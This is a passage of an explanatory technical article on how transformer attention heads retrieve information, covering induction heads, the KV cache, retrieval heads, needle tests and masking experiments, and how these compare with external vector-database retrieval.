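# Retrieval and routing inside transformers, and whether they replace external memory stores

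## How attention looks things up, and how a vector database does

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current large language models. It reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each position it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Predicting well often requires information from elsewhere, such as a name forty pages back or a fact that was in the training data but isn't in the prompt. Some parts of the network retrieve this information. Engineers also build a second kind of lookup outside the network, in which a program searches a collection of documents and adds what it finds to the prompt. Whether the first kind can replace the second depends largely on how each works.

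### The parts of a transformer

Every token starts as a learned vector, its embedding. Each position in the text then carries one running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, this vector is 768 numbers long. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) treat the stream as a communication channel that does no processing and keeps whatever one component writes available to every later component unless something deletes it. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into a score, or logit, for each possible next token.

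A transformer updates the vector at each position using two kinds of component, feed-forward layers (MLPs) and attention heads. A feed-forward layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. These layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and much of the information a model has without being given it in the prompt seems to be stored there. Attention heads are the only components that carry information from one position to another, so any lookup in the prompt has to go through them.

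### One lookup, worked through

At each position, a head computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at all positions up to and including that one, and returns a weighted mix of the values:

$$o = \operatorname{softmax}\left(\frac{qK^{\mathsf{T}}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here $q$ is the query, the rows of $K$ and $V$ are the keys and values, and $d$ is the length of a key. The product $qK^{\mathsf{T}}$ gives one match score per token. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores from growing too large, and softmax turns them into positive weights that sum to one.

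In the text "Oslo is cold. Lima is warm. The weather in Oslo is", a head at the final "is" might have scaled match scores of 4 for "cold", 1 for "warm" and 0 for "The". If we ignore the other tokens, softmax raises $e$ to each score, which gives 54.6, 2.7 and 1, and divides each result by their sum, 58.3. The weights are about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, so the head returns a vector that is mostly the value of "cold", with a little of the value of "warm".

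This lookup always returns something, because the weights must sum to one even when nothing matches. Elhage and colleagues observed that heads with no good match tend to put their attention on a default token, often the first one, whose value vector is small and so adds little. A token's weight also depends on the scores of the other tokens. If one token scores 4 and a thousand others score 0, the good match gets only 5% of the weight. To get back to 94%, its score would have to rise to about 9.7. A head that works in a short text can therefore fail in a long one, even if the right token matches just as well.

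### Where a head looks and what it carries

The formula hides a useful division. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write a head's work in terms of two combined matrices. If $x_i$ is the residual stream at the current position and $x_j$ the stream at an earlier one, then

$$\text{score}_{ij} = \frac{x_i W_{QK}\, x_j^{\mathsf{T}}}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

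where $a_{ij}$ is the weight after softmax. The QK circuit, the first matrix, decides where the head looks. The OV circuit decides what it carries back once it has looked. If an experimenter records the attention weights and holds them fixed, the head's output becomes a simple linear function of what it reads.

The division causes errors. If a head in a one-layer model learns to continue "keep … in" with "mind" and "keep … at" with "bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because its OV circuit promotes both endings whenever the head attends to "keep", whichever word came last. Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in the weights of small models. A head also often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions of a residual stream that may have thousands, so it retrieves only part of what is stored at the source position.

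### Induction heads

The best-understood lookup in transformers is the induction head, which continues a phrase that has occurred before. Suppose a text mentions "Ilse Brandt", with each name a single token, and reaches "Ilse" again pages later. The lookup then runs as follows.

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head at "Brandt" attends one position back and writes into Brandt's residual stream a note of which token came before: "Ilse".
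2. In a later layer, the induction head computes its keys partly from those notes. The key at "Brandt" now encodes "preceded by Ilse".
3. At the second "Ilse", the induction head's query encodes "Ilse". It matches the key at "Brandt", so the head attends there.
4. The head's OV circuit copies the identity of "Brandt" to the current position, which raises the logit for "Brandt" as the next token.

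Elhage and colleagues call the link between the two heads K-composition, because the first head's output feeds into the second head's keys. They later found a bug in the code behind one of their diagrams. The corrected diagram still shows the link to the previous-token head, but it also shows that two of the induction heads draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens, so even the textbook case is slightly more complicated than the four steps.

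Without the first layer, the key at "Brandt" would depend only on "Brandt" and its position, so it could not match "Ilse". *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that a one-layer transformer can solve the task on inputs of $n$ tokens only if the product of its number of heads, its embedding dimension and its bits of precision grows in proportion to $n$. With two layers, a fixed number of heads and dimensions is enough, and the precision need only grow with the logarithm of $n$. The proof uses a communication problem in which one person holds a list of bits, another holds a position in the list, and only the first may send anything. For the second to learn the right bit every time, the first must send as many bits as the list contains. A small one-layer transformer that solved induction would let the first person encode the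 whole list in a few sums, using fewer bits than the list contains, which is impossible. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) shows that two layers also suffice for heads that match the last several tokens instead of one.

In large models, the mechanism is harder to read from the weights, so researchers identify induction heads by their behaviour. Under the definition in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), when the model reads a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and its output must raise the logit of that attended token. The usual induction score measures only the attention. For example, *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) feeds a model the same 1,000 tokens twice and averages the attention that each token in the second copy pays to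 the token just after its earlier occurrence.

Besides heads that copy literally, token by token, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found heads that copy whole words or names, which they describe in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*. When the model is about to copy "windowpane", a token-level head attends to the next fragment, "window", while a concept-level head attends to the last fragment, "ane", where the model has gathered the meaning of the whole word. Concept-level heads matter for translation, where the word fragments of the two languages do not line up. *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists many other types, including retrieval heads, which locate a passage in a long document.

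### The KV cache

A model generates text one token at a time, and each new token needs the keys and values of all the earlier ones. Recomputing them at every step would be wasteful, so the software keeps them in memory. This is the KV cache, and it is the thing that attention actually searches. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, gives its size in bytes for a text of $s$ tokens as

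$$B = 2\, L\, n_{kv}\, d_h\, s\, w$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $n_{kv}$ the number of key-value heads per layer, $d_h$ the length of each key, $w$ the bytes per number, and the 2 counts keys and values. Llama-3-70B, an open model from 2024, has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and keys of length 128. At two bytes per number that makes 327,680 bytes per token, or 42 GB for a text of 128,000 tokens. A million tokens would need 328 GB, more than four of the 80 GB processors that were standard for that model's generation.

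Besides storing the cache, the model must read it again for each token it generates. Newer designs use less memory per token. DeepSeek-V2 stores a compressed vector in place of full keys and values, which takes about 69,000 bytes per token, but its cache still grows in proportion to the text's length. Other methods discard tokens that have attracted little attention. Singh points out that this is dangerous for lookups because discarded tokens can't be recovered, and a task whose answer may lie anywhere in the text fails abruptly once too many are gone. Methods that keep the full cache and read only a relevant part of it at each step avoid that loss, though they save no memory.

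### How an external store works

A program separate from the language model runs the external store. Before any question arrives, the program splits the documents into passages of perhaps a few hundred tokens, often with some overlap so that a sentence on a boundary appears whole in at least one of them. An embedding model, usually much smaller than the language model, turns each passage into a single vector. It is trained to give similar texts similar vectors. A vector database stores these vectors and an index for searching them.

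In dense retrieval, the same embedding model turns the question into a vector, and the database returns the passages whose vectors are nearest to it. An exact search compares the question with every stored vector. Large collections use approximate indexes, which allow a search to check only a small fraction of the vectors but sometimes miss the best passage. One such index is a graph that links each vector to its neighbours, so the search can follow the links to vectors closer to the question.

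BM25, an older method, ranks passages by the words they share with the question:

$$\text{score}(D,Q)=\sum_{t \in Q} \text{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{f(t,D)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,D)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|D|}{\overline{|D|}}\right)}$$

$\text{IDF}(t)$ is larger for rarer words, $f(t,D)$ counts how often the word $t$ occurs in passage $D$, and the fraction at the end compares the passage's length with the average. The constant $k_1$ limits the reward for repetition, and $b$ limits the reward for length. With $k_1$ at 1.2 and a passage of average length, a word that occurs once contributes its IDF, ten occurrences contribute 1.96 times that, and the multiple stays below 2.2 however often the word occurs. BM25 is good at finding part numbers and unusual names. It misses passages that make the same point in other words. Dense retrieval is better at finding those, and many systems run both and merge the results.

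A reranker, a model that reads the question and one passage together, can then reorder the top hundred or so candidates. Because the words of each text can attend to the words of the other, reranking is more accurate than comparing two separately computed vectors, but it is far too slow to run on the whole collection. Finally, the program puts the best few passages into the prompt, and the language model answers from them. The whole process is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). It involves two lookups, first in the store to find the passages and then through attention to find the answer within them.

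### The two lookups compared

Attention and vector databases both compare a query vector with stored vectors, often using a dot product. They differ in nearly everything else, so this similarity alone doesn't mean that one could replace the other.

| | Attention over the KV cache | External store |
|---|---|---|
| What it holds | Keys and values for every token, at every layer | Passages of text, each with a vector or an entry in a word index |
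| Who writes it | The model, while reading the prompt | An indexing program, run by whoever maintains the collection |
| How long it lasts | Usually until the conversation or request ends | Until someone deletes it |
| How to change it | Recompute everything after the changed token | Replace one passage |
| How cost grows | Memory, and reading per new token, grow in step with the text | Storage grows in step with the collection; approximate search time grows much more slowly |

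How long a cache lasts is partly a choice. When many prompts begin with the same text, such as a long set of instructions, servers already keep the cache for that text and reuse it across requests. Reuse is simple only for text at the start of a prompt, because the keys and values of a passage depend on everything before it.

If a vector database stores one vector of 1,024 two-byte numbers for each 512-token passage, the vector takes 4 bytes per token and the text takes roughly 4 more. The cache of Llama-3-70B takes about 40,000 times as much as the two together, but it allows a much finer search. The model has 64 query heads in each of its 80 layers, so it performs 5,120 lookups for every token it generates, each with a new query that reflects what the model has computed so far. A basic RAG system makes one query per question, before the model begins to answer.

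### Two meanings of routing

The word "routing" has two uses in this field. Attention routes information between positions. Every token passes through the same heads, but the earlier tokens each head reads from vary. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router chooses which parameters process a token by sending it to a few of many feed-forward networks. This step moves no information between positions. A mixture-of-experts model does both kinds of routing, usually in every layer or nearly every layer, but evidence about one kind is not evidence about the other. For example, knowing that a router sent the token "Oslo" to expert 17 doesn't help determine where in the prompt the weather in Oslo appeared.

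### How researchers show that a component retrieves

The easiest evidence to collect is the attention pattern, which shows where a head looks in a single run of the model. It does not show whether the model used the information the head retrieved, and some attention goes to default tokens when a head finds nothing better. The pattern can also make a head's purpose hard to see. The previous-token head in the induction circuit appears only to look one step back, and its importance is visible only in how a later head uses the information it passes on. Feucht and colleagues measured how closely attention matches causal effect. In Llama-2-7b, heads' attention to the next token to copy had a correlation of 0.63 with their measured effect on copying. For concept-level heads, the correlation was 0.44. Attention patterns are therefore a decent guide to which heads to test, but they are a poor substitute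 for the tests.

Correlation with success is somewhat more informative, but easy to overinterpret. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and found that induction heads formed at the same time as the models' use of context sharply improved. They had causal evidence for small models, but described their evidence for large ones as correlational. Across eight small open models, *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found a positive correlation between a model's strongest induction score and its gain from context, but with so few models the correlation was not statistically significant (ρ = 0.57, p = 0.139).

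Something else may also drive both quantities. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, which encode the task that a set of examples demonstrates. The two groups hardly overlap, but function-vector heads typically rank around the 90th to 95th percentile on induction score. A study that scored heads only for induction would therefore attribute some of the function-vector heads' effects to induction heads.

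Masking goes further by switching a component off and measuring what the model can no longer do. The result means little without a control, since removing any large group of heads might do harm. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, grouped the heads of GPT-2 small using the weights alone, then froze the output of a 30-head group that contained all five known induction heads. The model lost 94.7% of its gain from seeing a random sequence a second time. Freezing random sets of the same size, spread over the same layers, removed a median of 1.9%. Freezing only the five induction heads removed 60.8%, so a list of just those heads would have missed much of the mechanism.

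The choice of control can reverse a conclusion. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the top induction heads, models got worse at learning tasks from ten examples. When they repeated the test but spared the top 2% of function-vector heads, the damage in models above a billion parameters was about the same as from removing random heads. They also measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token than the 50th, and there induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models. Both measures had been called in-context learning, which explains much of the earlier disagreement. Other parts of the layer can also serve as controls. *Reading Without a Reader* reports that in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, masking the feed-forward layer beside the top induction head hurt copying more than masking the head did.

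Masking a component can also understate its role. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe backup heads that compensate for a missing head, in one study restoring about 70% of the lost effect. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, interpret such cases differently. They gradually weakened a signal instead of deleting it, in four models judging whether statements were true. Of 81 downstream units, 52 opposed the signal in proportion to its strength, even in the intact model. Removing the signal also removes their opposition, which looks like a repair although nothing has switched on. Under either interpretation, a small drop after masking does not prove that a component was idle. The drop also depends on what the experimenter puts in the component's place (zeros, an average, or the state from another input). *Size-Matched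 Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that studies often leave this and other choices implicit.

Activation patching is a narrower and more precise test than masking. The experimenter runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", and copies one internal state from the first run into the second. If the answer shifts from Paris towards Rome, that state carried information about the landmark. Patching holds constant everything the prompts share, such as the language and the type of question, which masking cannot do.

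Copying a state from a working run into a broken one tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying from broken to working tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with two components that feed a third. If the third needs both, restoring only one does not restore the behaviour, so only the necessity test detects them. If it needs just one of the two, breaking either one alone does no harm, so only the sufficiency test detects them. Redundant heads fit the second case, so a head can pass a patching test and look dispensable under masking without an error in either experiment.

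Patching results hold for the prompts used and may not carry over to others. A patched state can also produce its effect through a pathway that is normally inactive. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore counts the evidence for a circuit as strong only if patching restores the behaviour, masking destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect appears on examples not used to find the circuit. Few claims about retrieval inside transformers meet all four conditions, and most of the experiments that come close used open models with fewer than ten billion parameters.

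## Heads that copy from a long document

In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed that models rely mainly on a small set of attention heads to answer from a long prompt. They named these retrieval heads and searched for them in the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen 1.5 model families. In their account, a retrieval head finds the passage relevant to a question and copies it into the answer, even from tens of thousands of tokens back, whereas an induction head continues a repeated phrase. Most later studies use their definition or a simplified version of it.

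### The needle test and the retrieval score

The definition uses the needle test, which Greg Kamradt published in 2023. The tester hides one sentence (the needle) in a long irrelevant text (the haystack) and asks the model about it. One common needle is that the best thing to do in San Francisco is eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. Wu and colleagues chose needles unrelated to the haystack and checked by hand that the model could not answer from memory, so a correct answer had to come from the prompt.

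At each token of the answer, a head gets credit for a copy if it meets two conditions:

1. The token the model is producing occurs in the needle.
2. The input token that receives the head's highest attention weight lies inside the needle and is that same token.

If $k$ is the set of needle tokens and $g_h$ the set of tokens that head $h$ copied, then

$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

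For example, the needle "The code for the east gate is blue seven nine" has ten tokens if each word counts as one. As the model repeats the whole sentence, one head's attention peaks on the matching word at "blue", "seven" and "nine", and somewhere else at the other seven steps. The head's score is 3/10, or 0.3.

For each model, Wu and colleagues used three needles, each with its own question and haystack. They tried 20 text lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens and 10 depths at each length, for about 600 tests. A head counted as a retrieval head if its average score was above 0.1. This threshold is low, since a head can pass by copying slightly more than one token in ten every time, or by copying the whole needle in slightly more than one test in ten. To tell such cases apart, the researchers also counted how often each head copied at least one token. In a long-context version of Llama-2-7B,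 12 heads copied something in every test, and in Yi-6B-200K, 36 did. Weaker heads responded only to particular phrases, such as the one naming the park.

The score is based on attention, so a head with a high score is only a candidate cause. Other components may have caused the model to write "blue".

### What the first tests found

In models from 6 to 34 billion parameters, only 3 to 6% of heads passed the threshold, and between 45 and 73% never copied a needle token. Base models and their variants had nearly the same retrieval heads, with scores correlating above 0.8 whether developers had trained the variant on longer texts, tuned it for chat or converted it into a mixture of experts. Between families the correlation was below 0.1, but this means little because the numbering of heads is arbitrary, and nothing in training would give the fifth head of layer 20 the same role in two unrelated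 models.

Wu and colleagues then masked heads and tested the models on new needles. Masking the top 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of the total, lowered every model's needle score to below 50 out of 100. Masking 50 random heads lowered the scores far less. The masked models still wrote fluently. For example, one recommended going to the beach when asked about San Francisco.

The models failed in three ways. In incomplete retrieval, the answer included the sandwich but omitted the park. This began once the heads scoring above 0.4 were masked, leaving only weaker heads that each responded to part of the needle. With more heads masked, hallucination became common, with the model inventing an answer. When a model hallucinated, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token of the input, as heads usually do when they have no good match. In wrong extraction, which also happened in unmasked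 models, the retrieval heads were active but attended to the wrong part of the haystack.

To test whether retrieval heads matter outside needle tests, Wu and colleagues gave Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 recent news articles with questions that GPT-4 had written about them. Masking retrieval heads reduced F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, by 9.2% and 23.1% in the two comparisons they report. Masking random heads had no significant effect. The losses were much smaller than the collapse on needle tests. F1 gives credit for partly correct answers, and a news article may also contain several passages that lead to the same answer, whereas a needle test has only one.

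On three benchmarks of knowledge, multi-step questions and school mathematics, masking either kind of head made little difference when the model gave only its answer. When the model wrote out intermediate steps, known as chain-of-thought reasoning, masking retrieval heads made it get many more questions wrong, often because it overlooked facts stated in the question. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) repeated this kind of test with better controls, on Qwen and Gemma models that reason about items scattered through a long text. It selected heads on one set of inputs, tested them on another, and compared them with equal numbers of heads from the same layers. Masking the selected heads still harmed the model's ability to name the next item more than masking the comparison heads did.

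If so few heads use the distant text, a server could keep the full KV cache for those heads and only the entries for recent tokens for the rest. Wu and colleagues suggested this, and later systems adopted it.

### The same test in other model families

Bayram (2026), in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, tested whether retrieval heads still form when developers raise the base of rotary position embeddings (RoPE), a setting they increase to let a model handle longer texts. Most open models use RoPE, which rotates pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position, so the match between a query and a key depends on the distance between them. In a head with $d$ dimensions and base $\theta$, pair $i$ turns by $\theta^{-2i/d}$ radians per token. The fastest pair completes a turn in about six tokens. With 128 dimensions, the slowest takes about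 54,000 tokens at a base of 10,000, and about 5 million at a base of 1,000,000.

The needle was a passphrase of five random characters hidden among extracts from old books, in texts of up to 8,192 tokens. Bayram's simplified detector measures how often a head's attention peaks anywhere in the needle when the model begins its answer.

| Model | RoPE base | Heads that pass | Needle accuracy, these heads masked | Needle accuracy, random heads masked |
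|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10,000 | 42 (4.1%) | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 500,000 | 47 (4.6%) | – | – |
| OLMo-2-7B | 500,000 | 87 (8.5%) | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1,000,000 | 59 (7.5%) | 0.58 | 1.00 |

A higher base was not associated with fewer retrieval heads, but the four models also differ in training data, tokenizer and architecture, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the base. The masking result is clearer because both masked models had scored a perfect 1.00 beforehand, and masking the same number of random heads made no difference. However, Qwen2.5 still found more than half the passphrases with its detected retrieval heads masked, so those heads were not its only means of retrieval.

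Bayram also traced which part of the position signal the heads use. In OLMo-2's 30 strongest retrieval heads, zeroing the 32 slowest-turning of 128 dimensions cut accuracy to 0.18, compared with 0.98 when 32 random dimensions were zeroed. Zeroing only 16 slow dimensions gave an accuracy of 0.885, and the same change in other heads of the same layers had no effect. Slow-turning pairs of dimensions can distinguish positions thousands of tokens apart without completing a turn, so long-range lookup may require them.

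The existence of an important group of heads is much more certain than its exact membership. A stricter detector, which follows attention throughout the answer, shared only 22% of its heads with the simple one in Qwen2.5 and 47% in OLMo-2. The list also changes with text length. In the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B, *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) found that the heads detected at 8,000 and at 128,000 tokens overlapped only in part. Yet masking the heads detected at 8,000 tokens reduced text retrieval to 9.1% and image retrieval to zero in the longest inputs, and masking those detected at 128,000 tokens reduced both to zero in short inputs. Bayram worked alone, used only needle tests, and masked heads only in inputs of up to 4,096 tokens, so the study supports the original finding for literal lookup but provides little evidence about harder questions.

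### What long-context training changes

Wu and colleagues called retrieval heads intrinsic, meaning that ordinary training on short texts already produces them. Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026), in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, tested this directly by training 600-million-parameter models on 100 billion tokens in texts of 4,096 tokens, then on 8 billion more in texts of 262,144. After the training on longer texts, the average number of retrieval heads had risen from 4 to 7 in the design with the narrowest heads and from 5 to 6.3 in the design with the widest, and neither design had lost any of its original ones.

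In *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same growth in a much larger model, Tencent's 80-billion-parameter Hunyuan-A13B. Over 200 billion tokens of long-context training, both the number of retrieval heads and the average score of the original ones increased. The core group is therefore "intrinsic" in origin, but long-context training strengthens it and adds more heads.

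Liang and colleagues also found that the needle test stops being informative early. Accuracy was 100% from 50 billion tokens on, while the probability the model assigned to the correct answer kept improving until about 150 billion. They propose retrieval scores as a low-compute way to monitor training, since the average score correlated at 0.79 with later benchmark results. But plain needle accuracy correlated at 0.75, and in a single training run almost any two measures that improve over time will correlate.

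Having more retrieval heads does not by itself make a model better at using long documents. Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2025), in *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, extended the context of two models from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens by training them on either real or artificial questions. On questions that require linking three facts, Llama-3-8B reached an F1 of 0.45 when trained on real data, and 129 of its heads had a retrieval score above zero. It reached 0.41 with 112 such heads when trained on realistic artificial text, and 0.32 with 74 when trained on purely symbolic lookups in lists of made-up codes. The heads from artificial data were mostly a subset of those from real data, and the more closely the two sets of retrieval scores matched, the better the model did on the real task.

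Zhao and colleagues then used activation patching between models. They copied the outputs of 71 heads from the model trained on real data into a model trained on symbolic lookups, which had scored 0.48 on single-fact questions. The score rose to 0.73 when both models used the patched heads for retrieval, compared with 0.50 for random heads and 0.43 for heads used only by the real-data model. After symbolic training, the model used many of the right heads, but not well. On some other datasets the same patch did nothing or made the model worse, including one where F1 fell from 0.37 to 0.29. These mixed results fit their conclusion that the right retrieval heads are necessary but not sufficient.

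Part of what models lack for retrieval may lie outside attention. Tokui and colleagues repeated their long-context training with the attention matrices frozen, training only other parts such as embeddings and feed-forward layers. Models with the widest heads still gained 7.35 points on a set of retrieval tasks, and training the attention matrices as well added only 2.32 points. A head can match only what earlier components have written at each position, so retrieval can improve substantially even if the head's weights don't change.

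### Training a model against its own masked version

Masking can also supply training data. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, developed a method called RetMask, which has a model answer ordinary user requests twice, once intact and once with its retrieval heads masked. It then trains the intact model to prefer the first answer, $y_w$, to the second, $y_l$, by minimising

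$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

averaged over all requests $x$. Here $\pi$ gives the probabilities of the model in training, $\pi_0$ those of the original model, $\beta$ controls how far the two may diverge, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the intact answer becomes more likely, relative to the original model, than the masked one.

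On HELMET, a benchmark of long-document tasks, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's score at 128,000 tokens from 46.40 to 48.68. The requests averaged only 64 tokens, so the model improved on long texts without training on any. A control that masked the same number of other heads to produce the worse answers scored 47.19. About a third of the gain therefore came from contrast with any damaged version of the model, and the rest depended on masking the retrieval heads. Citing sources (3.09 to 5.25) and reranking passages (13.73 to 18.16) improved most in relative terms, and the control fell well short on both. Summarisation gained the most points (27.81 to 33.45), but the control did slightly better (34.62). Simple recall was already near its ceiling and barely changed, and the control did better on it too.

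This is useful evidence because the benefit appears in an intact model. The evidence from Qwen3-8B is weaker. Its score rose from 44.73 to 45.62 at the same length, but it reached 45.86 when the contrasts came from masking random heads. Ma and Okazaki point out that retrieval scores are less concentrated in Qwen3, so the unmasked heads can make up for the masked ones and the two answers differ less. That explanation is reasonable but not well established, with only four models tested.

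### Copying words and finding meaning

The needle test and the retrieval score both favour literal copying, because the answer repeats the needle's words and the score counts only repeated words. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) raised this objection when it proposed a different score. The problem extends beyond the original detector. *HeadMem* (2026) selected its own set of 16 heads and lowered Llama's score from 82.5 to 54.4 by masking them. It found that these heads miss evidence that shares no token with the question.

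Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, measured how much this matters. In their example, a head attends to "Eiffel Tower" in the needle while its output promotes "Yuki", the correct answer. The head has retrieved what the question needed, but it scores zero under the copy conditions because the attended token and the written token differ. Their method scores a head by how much its output from needle positions raises the correct answer's logit, compared with its output from the rest of the text.

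On questions that share few or no words with the needle, Qwen3-8B scored 0.401 on a measure of overlap with the correct answer. Masking the 50 heads with the highest copy scores lowered the score to 0.292, while masking 50 heads chosen by the new method lowered it to 0.000. Masking random heads left it between 0.358 and 0.402. The copying heads therefore contribute to answering these questions, but the model can answer many of them without those heads. Only two heads in Qwen3-8B ranked in the top ten under both methods.

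The new method has an obvious weakness. It selects heads that push towards the correct answer, so removing them should harm the answer anyway. Gema and colleagues checked for this by masking heads that contribute just as strongly to the answer but draw mainly on text outside the needle, and performance stayed near the baseline. The objection to literal copying therefore shows that the original score doesn't identify every retrieval head, but it doesn't refute the broader claim that a limited group of heads handles retrieval from the prompt.

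A detector that compares words can miss what a head is responding to, because a word's position can also hold information about other words. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic tool for inspecting attention heads and uses it on the company's Claude Haiku 3.5. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. An earlier head had written information about Zambia into the position of that "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08, so the head was responding to the stored information about the country.

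### When other heads compensate

Masking understates a head's role if other components compensate, and *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that whole attention layers can do this. This is mainly a problem for small effects. Any compensation did not prevent a fall from 1.00 to 0.00, but Qwen2.5's fall to 0.58 may understate what its retrieval heads normally do.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that models often compensate for the loss of a single head in a later layer, but only partially. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for this self-repair in Llama-3.1-8B during needle tests. At each step they ran the model once to see which heads were copying, masked some of them and ran the step again. When they masked five or more, an average of 4.5 to 7 of the model's 20 strongest retrieval heads started copying in response. Accuracy still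 fell from 1.0 to 0.0 once they had masked 20. This test is especially severe because they masked heads that were already copying the correct token. It is stronger evidence that the substitutes were inadequate than it is about which heads matter in general.

Redundancy can also hide an effect. Bayram removed slow-turning dimensions from increasing shares of the detected heads in Qwen2.5-14B. Accuracy fell by 0.045 with 30% of the heads changed, by 0.585 with 50% and by 0.975 with 100%. An experimenter who stopped at 30% could have concluded that the heads hardly used these dimensions.

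Masking can also overstate a head's importance. Setting a head's output to zero may give later layers inputs unlike any in training, and random heads are a weak control if most contribute little to the task. Gema and colleagues reduced the first problem by replacing each masked head's query with its average, and the collapse still occurred. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* partly addressed the second by comparing heads within the same layers.

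### Heads with several jobs

Masking a head removes everything it does, including work unrelated to retrieval. Luger and colleagues found a head with several jobs in an early layer of Claude Haiku 3.5. Earlier work had identified it as helping to track line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. On a broad sample of text, it also connected the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the two tokens of a year, attending from "776" back to "1" in 1776. The head's internal vectors fell into separate clusters for the three jobs. Someone who masked the head and saw worse line breaks could easily have missed its other two jobs.

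Another head in the same model, by contrast, was known for selecting answers to multiple-choice questions but turned out to be active in dialogue and classification as well. Luger and colleagues think it does one general job, helping the model repeat earlier content by finding the item it is about to mention. They are not certain, because they examined only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to test. If they are right, the multiple-choice task revealed only part of a real retrieval function and made it look much more specialised than it is. Zhao and colleagues, however, found signs of specialisation in Llama-3-8B. Retrieval scores were very similar for two question-answering tasks (0.84 on a scale where 1 means identical proportions), but less similar between those tasks and one that asked for the numbers of supporting documents (0.44 and 0.59).

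The best way to address this worry is to check what else the interventions damage. When Gema and colleagues masked their heads, the models could still name a city's country and do simple arithmetic. Bayram's removal of 16 slow dimensions raised OLMo-2's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts ordinary text, by only 0.9%. The same change raised Qwen2.5's perplexity by 10%, so the affected dimensions in that model clearly serve other purposes too. These checks rule out general damage as the main explanation for the failures, but they cover only a few tasks and can't show that retrieval is all the heads do. The three-job head doesn't settle the matter either. It sits in an early layer, mostly connects nearby tokens, and stood out because its jobs were so easy to separate. Luger and colleagues note that heads that often attend over long distances have been studied less, and those heads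 matter most for long documents.

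## Heads that find relevant text without copying it

Suppose a lease lets either side end it "on ninety days' written notice", and a tenant asks how many months that is. The answer, "three", does not appear in the lease. The copying score counts only repeated words, so finding the right clause does not raise a head's score here. The score also measures heads only while the model writes its answer, so it misses any head that finds the clause earlier, as the model reads the question.

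### Scoring heads by what the question attends to

*Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* proposes a score that avoids both problems. It adds up the attention that goes from the question to the passages containing the evidence:

$$\text{QRscore}_h(q) = \frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{d \in D^*}\sum_{i \in q}\sum_{j \in d} A^{h}_{i \to j}$$

Here $q$ is the set of question tokens, $D^*$ is the set of relevant passages, and $A^{h}_{i \to j}$ is head $h$'s attention weight from token $i$ to token $j$. For example, if a question has four tokens whose attention weights on the relevant passage are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1, the head's score is their average, 0.2.

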